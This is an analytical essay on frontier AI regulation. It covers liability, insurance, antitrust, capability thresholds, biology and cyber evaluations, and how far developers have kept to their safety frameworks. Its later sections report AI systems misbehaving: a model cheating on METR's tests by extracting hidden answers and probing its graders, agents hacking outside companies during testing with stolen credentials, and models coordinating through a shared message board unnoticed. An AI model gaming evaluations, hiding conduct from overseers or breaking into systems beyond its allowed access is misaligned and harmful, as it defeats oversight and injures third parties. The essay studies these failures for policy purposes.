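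The EU will start treating standalone software as a product under strict liability on 9 December 2026, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Victims will then have to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The AI Act still applies, so the EU will have both strict liability and safety duties.

The lawsuit against OpenAI tests how far existing American law can go. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, and says the attack was one of 80 known incidents. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found. If Bonta wins, the case will show that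 courts can impose safeguards even on models a company is only testing.

But Bonta filed the suit four months after the attack, and the industry may have changed by the time a court decides. The fines might also be small. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that the state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000. A court could count differently, though, and the claim on profits could be worth far more. Bonta also complains that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI hasn't been transparent. Courts need evidence, so liability works better with a floor of required disclosure.

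### Harms too large to compensate

Liability can't make a company pay more than it has. In the example above, a developer worth $100 billion could lose at most $100 billion, even in a disaster that did $1 trillion of damage. The safeguard would then save the developer only $50 million a year on average, so the developer wouldn't spend $200 million on it. The developer would have to be worth at least $400 billion before the safeguard paid for itself. Economists call a company in this position *judgment-proof*. Money also can't compensate people who have died, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no working court to order payment.

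Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists other reasons why AI developers may take too little care, including the race for market share, overconfident founders and the hope of a government bailout. He also distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's buyers from those that hurt other people. Customers can punish a company for selling them something dangerous, so the market adds to the pressure from liability. Market pressure is much weaker when the victims weren't customers.

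This distinction undermines Zuckerberg's argument in the worst cases. Customers want agents that follow their instructions, but a model that helped a terrorist make a pathogen would also be aligned with its user. Market pressure should therefore reduce the number of agents that delete their owners' files or spend their money without permission, but it does little for the victims of an attack, who may not be the developer's customers. Hugging Face, for example, was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the July attack.

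The available ratings don't suggest that market incentives have been enough so far. CSIS cites the organisation SaferAI, which rated the risk management of every company it assessed as weak or very weak and gave the best a score of 34 per cent. It also cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm, such as bioterrorism. Companies may have improved since, and the Muse delay is evidence that a developer can put safety ahead of a release date. But Meta chose the length of the delay and decided when the model was safe enough. Lina Khan formerly chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, and she calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*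 (2026).

Compulsory insurance might fix part of the problem. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that didn't fund his research, proposes a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes. A specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would cover the few leading companies. It could inspect developers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover a model without certain safeguards. His plan would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned, because the developer would still bear the risk.

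Such an insurer would in effect run a private system of safety levels and, like a regulator, would need to know when a model had become more dangerous. Lorica doubts that anyone can price risks with so little history. He also asks how a court would distinguish a fault in the model from a mistake by the company that deployed it. In the example, if victims could prove the developer's responsibility only a third of the time, even a company able to pay the full $1 trillion would expect the safeguard to save it only $167 million a year, less than the safeguard costs.

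### Whether stricter levels protect the leaders

The current FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, worries that new rules could harm competition. He said in September that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for barriers to entry that "will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that this was his personal opinion and that he didn't name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, also accuses Silicon Valley's incumbents of trying to shape the rules.

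Cumulative requirements are especially vulnerable to this criticism. Suppose a developer must spend a hypothetical $20 million to meet the first level, $50 million more for the second and another $200 million for the third. An established leader pays for each level as its models advance, using income from the previous model. When it reaches the third level, it owes $200 million, which is 1 per cent of its revenue if it earns $20 billion a year. A new company whose first model is at the third level owes all $270 million before it has sold anything. Any wait for approval adds to the newcomer's burden, because it has to pay for staff and computing in the meantime.

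The size of the barrier depends on a newcomer's other costs. If a frontier model costs $10 billion to develop, safety duties costing $270 million add less than 3 per cent. In August, Ferguson himself saw the main risks to competition in the supply of chips, energy and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). But he also thought that competitive models were getting cheaper to build. If the development cost fell to $1 billion, the same duties would add 27 per cent and might well deter a newcomer from trying.

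American laws deal with this by sparing small firms. California, for example, applies its fuller duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such exemptions suit a floor of paperwork and audits, because little is lost if a small company with a harmless model skips them, but they don't suit the highest capability levels, where a newcomer's model can be as dangerous as a leader's. A government that wants both safety and competition could pay for part of a newcomer's testing or require the leaders to share their safeguards, but it shouldn't waive the safeguards.

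Officials also disagree about how much competition there is to protect. Sacks calls OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly, while Ferguson describes competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious". If Sacks is right, two companies came to dominate the frontier without the help of an approval regime, though such a regime could still protect them from competitors. But if competition is as fierce as Ferguson says, a developer that slows down alone will quickly lose customers, which weakens Sacks's advice to "just do it".

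A rule can benefit the incumbents who back it and still protect the public, but their motives are a good reason to look closely at who writes and applies the rules. Sacks says METR, which Amodei suggests as an evaluator, is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. Lorica points to the credit-rating agencies, which took money from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top grades to many bad mortgage investments before the financial crisis. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail, using independent standards.

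### The antitrust objection to slowing down together

Amodei wants the government to issue a narrow antitrust waiver so that rival developers can hold certain conversations about safety. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as a deal between competitors to restrict output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Existing exemptions, such as one for joint research, give only partial protection.

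Critics of the antitrust waiver say that companies can already cooperate to prevent a catastrophe. Some experts cite an earlier statement by US antitrust authorities that companies may share information on cybersecurity. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, says his company has been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and sees no need for a waiver. The critics are probably right that companies can already share test results or warn one another of an attack. A promise not to train a larger model before next summer is different because it limits what customers can buy.

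Sacks overlooks this difference. He tells the two companies to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", but also says that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for them to "agree not to build it". That agreement could itself bring an antitrust case. Each company could lawfully decide on its own to slow down, but it would have no assurance that the other would do the same.

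A law that requires the same safeguards of every developer avoids this problem, because no company has to promise its rivals anything. The antitrust objection is much stronger against private pacts than against safety levels set by a legislature or an agency. It becomes relevant again if the government lets a body controlled by the leading developers set the standards, since they could choose requirements that their own models already meet and a newcomer's don't.

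## Can anyone tell when a model has reached the next level?

A law that requires the same safeguards of every developer at a given level works only if someone can tell which models have reached that level. This is harder for some dangers than for others. Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability directly by having it try to break into a test computer, but they can't safely observe it helping a terrorist make a pathogen. They have to infer from easier tasks how much help it would give.

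### From a feared harm to a verdict

To test for a biological danger, developers start with a harm, such as a person with little training using a model to make a pathogen and kill many people. They then define the model capability that could enable that harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an industry paper, six large developers had settled on nearly the same capability threshold. A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use.

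Evaluators then choose tasks that stand in for the capability, such as finding out why an experiment failed. They give the tasks to the model, or to people using it, and score the results. Finally, someone decides whether the scores mean the model has crossed the threshold.

A test of a model's capabilities can go wrong at each step. It may measure the wrong capability, since a model that is little use to novices could still help a trained biologist design something worse. The tasks may leave out the hardest parts, such as getting into a laboratory. The scores may be too low because participants use the model badly, or too high because the answers were in the model's training data.

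The final judgement is difficult even with perfect scores, because the companies haven't defined "significantly" and use different baselines. As of May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever else was publicly available at the time of the test. Suppose that 5 per cent of novices could complete a dangerous procedure with the tools of 2021, 10 per cent could with today's other tools, and 15 per cent could with a new model. The new model triples the success rate compared with the 2021 tools, but raises it by only half compared with today's other tools.

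The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to weigh several kinds of evidence together, because a single test will rarely show which level a model has reached. But it concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. Two careful companies could therefore see the same results and put the same model at different levels. That is tolerable under a voluntary policy, but it will be a problem for a law that imposes expensive duties at only one of those levels.

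### What a laboratory trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, with the safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

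Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This surprised most of the experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 47 biosecurity and virology specialists to predict the results. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without.

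So few people finished that the trial can't show that AI was useless. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. There were also signs that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew the cells, against 55 per cent of the others, and for 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That is reasonable evidence against those models having a very large effect for those users. Nobody has said whether making success 1.4 times as likely would count as "significant" help.

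Computer-based tests gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting the best out of them. A regulator who relied on computer-based tests would probably have moved the models of that period up a level, but one who waited for the laboratory trial might not have.

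The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. Some biologists thought the participants had failed because they lacked *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing. If so, better models wouldn't help much. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the chat records and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a list, which takes no manual skill. Of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials, 56 had chosen correctly according to the trial's original records, and only 12 of those went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The hands-on success rate was therefore up to 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than 21 per cent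 (12 of 56).

If good advice had brought all 60 people to the laboratory with the right plan, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. The true number would probably be lower, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

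*BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tested whether models can plan DNA cloning from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed only 27 per cent of the tasks that required a full protocol. It rarely failed because it lacked basic knowledge. More often it left out something like a control experiment, and its plans were convincing enough to mislead the people most likely to rely on them. When the evaluators allowed ten attempts at each task, it solved 36 of the 50, or 72 per cent. That higher score matters only if the user can recognise the good plan among the ten.

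So the 2025 trial isn't evidence that the models of late 2026 are safe, and the reanalysis doesn't show that they are dangerous. Finding out would require another trial with current models, and nobody appears to have published one.

### When the model cheats

Testing software skills should be easier, since the evaluator doesn't need a laboratory or any novices. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates, because the model kept cheating. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid programs in its intermediate submissions to find out how the evaluators would check its work.

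| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that is a year and a half of progress. The upper end of the middle row, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

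The right way to count depends on the danger being assessed. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can carry out a long research project should count stolen answers as failures. But if the concern is that a model might escape its developer's control, the theft is itself evidence of a dangerous skill, and a score of zero hides that evidence.

A shortage of long tasks makes the problem worse. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Cheating on a few tasks can therefore change a strong model's result considerably, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about how it was being evaluated.

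METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself, the highest level in the company's safety framework. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the trend is a poor guide when a model is much better than the trend would predict, which is the case that matters most. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

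### Moving up when nobody can rule out the danger

When tests are unclear, developers can move a model up a level unless the evidence shows that it isn't dangerous, rather than waiting for evidence that it is. OpenAI did this with Astra. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level, and it tightened its security before it knew for certain.

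After 25 days of doubt, OpenAI had concluded by 1 September that Astra was Critical. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra got full marks on a public test of its ability to turn known flaws into attacks. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Under expert supervision, it also broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a protected operating system.

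This is much stronger evidence than biologists have, because an evaluator can see whether an attack on a computer works. Even so, OpenAI had to use judgement, because its threshold refers to "many" real systems and the expert tests it described covered a browser and an operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical level could have argued that two systems did not count as "many".

In Astra's case the cautious decision turned out to be right. As a general rule, though, it would move many more models up a level, and METR's figures give an idea of how many. Suppose a law set the next level at a time horizon of 24 hours. Counting cheating as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate of 11.3 hours is well below this, but the interval reaches 40 hours, so nobody could rule out that the model had crossed the line. The top of the interval is about 3.5 times the estimate. If other models' intervals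 were equally wide, the rule would catch every model with an estimate above

24 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 6.9 hours.

With time horizons doubling every four months, models would reach 6.9 hours about seven months before they reached 24 hours. A developer that released a new model every two months would therefore have to apply the stricter safeguards to three or four more models than if the law used the best estimate. If the threshold already includes a safety margin, the legislature should check that it isn't counting the same uncertainty twice.

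As tests become too easy, they clear fewer models, because a test can rule out a danger only if models fail it. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR (2026) post by a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial. Once every new model passes, the test can't clear any of them. If nobody builds a harder one, each new frontier model moves up to the next level automatically, so the stricter requirements apply to every new generation, whether or not it has the dangerous capability.

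A large advantage of the cautious rule is that it gives developers a reason to test well. A developer that has to show its model is safe can use a precise test to avoid expensive safeguards, whereas it would gain from vague tests if a regulator had to prove the model dangerous. On balance, this makes the rule a good one for dangers that could kill many people, provided the law states how much doubt triggers the stricter safeguards, since nobody can rule out a danger completely. The law could require them whenever independent evaluators estimate a chance of more than, say, 5 per cent that a model has crossed the threshold. The evaluators would sometimes disagree about the number, but they would at least be estimating the same thing.

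### Counting compute instead

A compute threshold avoids most of these arguments. Engineers often estimate training compute as six operations for each of the model's parameters and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations,

which is just under the American threshold of 10^26. The developer can do this sum before it buys the electricity, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and the time they ran. Nobody has to recruit novices, and the model can't cheat.

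But better training methods can put a dangerous model below a fixed threshold, as with model B in the earlier example. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer. Astra solved far more of the DNA tasks with ten attempts at each than with one, using no extra training compute.

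At the same time, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many, assuming that the computing power used for AI grows about fourfold a year and that developers keep dividing it between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

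| Year | Models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

If the forecast is right, the EU's threshold will cover more than twice as many models at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2026. A relative threshold would keep the number steady, as the last column shows, but it would stop covering older models that are still dangerous.

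The forecast's precision is doubtful. Kumar and Manning checked that their method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had used those same years to build it. Newer counts are also much lower than the forecast. The Epoch AI estimates that CSIS cites come to three models above 10^26 and about eighteen above 10^25 by May 2026. Yet Kumar and Manning cite an earlier Epoch count of about thirty above 10^25 in April 2025. The number of models ever trained can't fall, so the two counts were probably made using different rules about which models to include. Developers can easily measure compute, but outsiders can't agree on how many models have passed a compute threshold. That is another reason to use compute only as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

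### Whether rules can keep up with releases

Even a reliable test is little use if the result comes too late. Epoch AI found that a model held the lead in AI capability for a median of about seven weeks before another overtook it. At that pace, the lead would change about seven times between California's yearly reviews of its definitions. It would change five or six times in the roughly nine months between the signing of New York's final law and the date it takes effect, and ten or more times in the roughly year and a half between the signing of Illinois's law and the start of its audits.

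Good evidence also takes a long time to produce. Four people spent more than a year preparing and running the laboratory trial, and four new frontier models came out during its eight weeks. The results appeared six months after the last session, by which time developers had replaced the models in the trial.

These comparisons make the problem look worse than it is, because a new leading model is often only slightly better than the last. How often models reach a new level matters more to a regulator. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" for cybersecurity, the level below Critical, in February 2026, and declared Astra Critical in September. Seven months is still too short for most legislatures to pass a new law, which is another reason to write several levels into one law and let an agency apply them.

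METR's post suggests running the slowest tests, which are laboratory trials, about twice a year on several models at a time, and using quicker tests for every release in between. The trials would show whether the quicker tests were still reliable. This makes sense for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial reveals a problem six months later, but it doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download. A legislature could reasonably demand stronger evidence of safety before a developer publishes weights than before it sells access.

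### What evidence would settle the dispute

The most useful biological evidence would come from a larger trial with current models. If about 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, a standard calculation suggests that researchers would need roughly 600 participants, four times as many as in 2025, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and even at four times that price, a larger one would be cheap compared with the safeguards that depend on its result. The trial should also include trained biologists, since a model could be dangerous in their hands before it is much use to a novice.

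Before such a trial starts, developers and regulators should write down which result would move a model up a level. METR's post gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. If nobody commits to a figure in advance, each side can explain away a result it doesn't like, as people did after the last trial.

Software tests need more tasks that are long and hard to cheat on. Evaluators also need to see more of what happens inside the companies. METR warns that if a future model misbehaved much less in tests, it might only have learned to hide its misbehavior, and that no outsider could check this without deep access to the developer's systems.

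The most direct test would be to have several independent teams assign the same models to levels without consulting one another. If the teams nearly always agreed, the objection that nobody can recognise the next level would be much weaker. If they agreed about cyberattacks but disagreed about biology, which seems the most likely result today, a legislature could write precise levels for cyberattacks and rely on the "cannot rule out" rule for biology. If they disagreed about everything, capability levels would be little better than guesses, and the case for a fixed floor would be much stronger.

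## Have developers met stricter requirements when they fell due?

Recognising that a model has reached the next level protects people only if its developer then puts the stricter safeguards in place. No law in force sets safeguards for each level, so the best evidence of whether developers do this comes from the companies' own safety frameworks, mainly Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

That evidence is easy to misread because a company can comply with its framework by changing it, as when the developer mentioned earlier raised its threshold just before a release. A fair record therefore has to include both the safeguards and any changes to the framework.

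| Case | Level | Safeguards | Changes to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3, as a precaution | In place at release | Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days earlier |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI's High for biology, as a precaution | In place at release, by OpenAI's account | None known between rating and release |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High for cybersecurity, as a precaution | Disputed | OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous |
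| Anthropic's internal models, July 2026 | Early-warning threshold for AI research, disputed | Anthropic reportedly activated part of its policy by November | Anthropic had updated the threshold |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical for cybersecurity | Tightened from August, before the rating was final | OpenAI had said it would rewrite its safety rules |

### The first models at a stricter level

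Anthropic nearly reached ASL-3 in February 2025. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says that members of the safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, soon to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the launch, even though rivals were releasing models quickly and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared. If the model had reached ASL-3 before the safeguards were ready, the policy would have required a stopgap, such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

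Three months later Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger, so it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. It added classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it strengthened its security, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. At an illustrative limit of one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy a one-terabyte file, which gives the company time to notice.

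The safeguards were ready on time, but eight days before the release Anthropic had weakened the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. This may have been sensible, since it's very hard to stop a skilled employee who needs access to the weights for work. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic dropped the requirement because it was unreasonable or because the company hadn't met it.

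Anthropic has kept its biological filters strict despite the drawbacks. In an October reply to a critic, reprinted by thezvi, Amodei said that biologists joke about how much the filters block and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. He also said that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. These are his own claims, but the one about biologists is more credible because a company wouldn't normally publicize that its product annoys scientists.

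OpenAI made similar decisions. It treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can operate a computer for its user, as High for biology in July 2025, without firm evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the February release broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards in case a High model acted against OpenAI's intentions, and the group said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, which it said this model couldn't do. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No court or regulator appears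 to have ruled on the claim.

OpenAI wrote the unclear sentence in its framework, chose how to read it and judged whether the model met the condition, though its reading may have been right. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but it's legally unclear what counts as a violation.

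### Dropping the promise to stop

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for a bigger model. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, from February 2026, under which it would stop for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Its main argument was that a careful company that stops alone leaves the frontier to less careful ones. In his November essay, Amodei calls the strategy behind this a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits or customers choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, other companies take more interest in it, and that the strategy works best if Anthropic is in the lead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

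thezvi thinks this is a bad bargain, because the race makes everyone build dangerous systems sooner while even the best safety practices remain inadequate. He adds that a company in second place can still set an example. Amodei partly agrees, since he says in a note to the essay that the strategy works less powerfully, but still works, from behind. That weakens the case for version 3.0. If a company can fall slightly behind without losing its influence, it can afford at least a short pause.

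If two companies are level and each will pause only when it is well ahead, neither will pause, however dangerous their models become. Anthropic's first policy did not allow the company to relax its safeguards on the grounds that a rival's model was equally dangerous. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

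Under version 3.0, Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports and a "roadmap" of dated safety goals. In February it set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company reached the goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it compared with the reward programmes it ran on its biological-weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but the goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have missed it, unlike a promise to "improve testing".

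Under the 2023 policy, a missing safeguard was supposed to stop the next model, whereas missing a roadmap goal is embarrassing but lets training continue. This is a large change for cumulative requirements, because a requirement due at a given level protects people only if the developer can't go past that level without meeting it.

### A threshold that Anthropic may have missed

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research. The company changed this threshold and the one for new biological and chemical weapons in 2026, according to the list of changes in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The report covers models the company had in July, including some unreleased ones.

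METR, an outside reviewer, wasn't sure that Anthropic had classified those models correctly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Both can be true because an early-warning threshold is set below the point of danger.

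The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises another METR study, an 11-week look at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But people are poor judges of this, and a 12-fold gain would be hard to reconcile with progress that only doubled in speed.

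Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her own reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had apparently already been passed. thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and adds that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times only six weeks earlier. The disagreement isn't surprising. If the threshold were, say, double the old pace, it would lie well inside METR's range, and careful people could disagree about whether it had been passed.

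Two weeks after METR's findings appeared, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy. The timing suggests that this was the part on AI research. If it was, and if METR's suspicion about July is correct, the safeguards started about four months late. If capability doubled every four months, as in the earlier examples, the models would have become twice as capable by then. Anthropic finished training two more internal models during those months.

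Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a good reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't justify keeping them from a regulator bound to secrecy.

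### What the frameworks commit companies to

Anthropic and OpenAI have the most detailed records, but they aren't typical. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, such as whether a company states how much risk it will accept and who can veto a release. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent.

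They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion.

| What the criteria cover | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible risks | 16% | 47% |
| Setting limits and measuring risk | 17% | 28% |
| Applying safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding and overseeing | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The gap on oversight is the hardest to excuse, because banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Those low scores have a better explanation, since nobody yet knows how to do this well for AI.

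The wording matters for anyone who hopes to turn these frameworks into law. Most companies write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", which commits them to no particular action. They also tend to promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them in advance. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker between versions without a clear justification, and concluded that the frameworks currently work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

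The study's scores, including Anthropic's 34 per cent, measure what companies have written down, and companies may do more or less than that in practice. The scores show whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. The standard comes from an earlier proposal for AI risk management, which three of the study's authors helped to write and which is based on industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Someone who thinks those industries are a poor model for AI will care less about the totals, but the findings about vague wording don't depend on the choice of standard, and they matter more here than the ranking. Anthropic's ranking is also out of date, because the company rewrote its policy after the study.

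### Safeguards during testing

Most of the stricter duties in these frameworks start when a company releases a model, but the worst failures of 2026 happened before release. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI's framework required safeguards before release for models rated High, but during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI hadn't yet rated any model Critical. thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board during months of training, which the company noticed only after the attack.

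Other developers had similar failures. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists several:

- Anthropic looked back through 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.
- Meta's Muse model hacked a company after a mistake in the setup of a test gave it access to the internet.
- Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, which Google disclosed in September after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

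If a single run caused each of Anthropic's three cases, about one run in 47,000 went wrong. That rate is too high when a company runs tests by the hundred thousand and a single failure means breaking into somebody else's computers, though it would be excellent for most software. More capable models would do more damage in each failure, so the acceptable rate has to fall as models improve.

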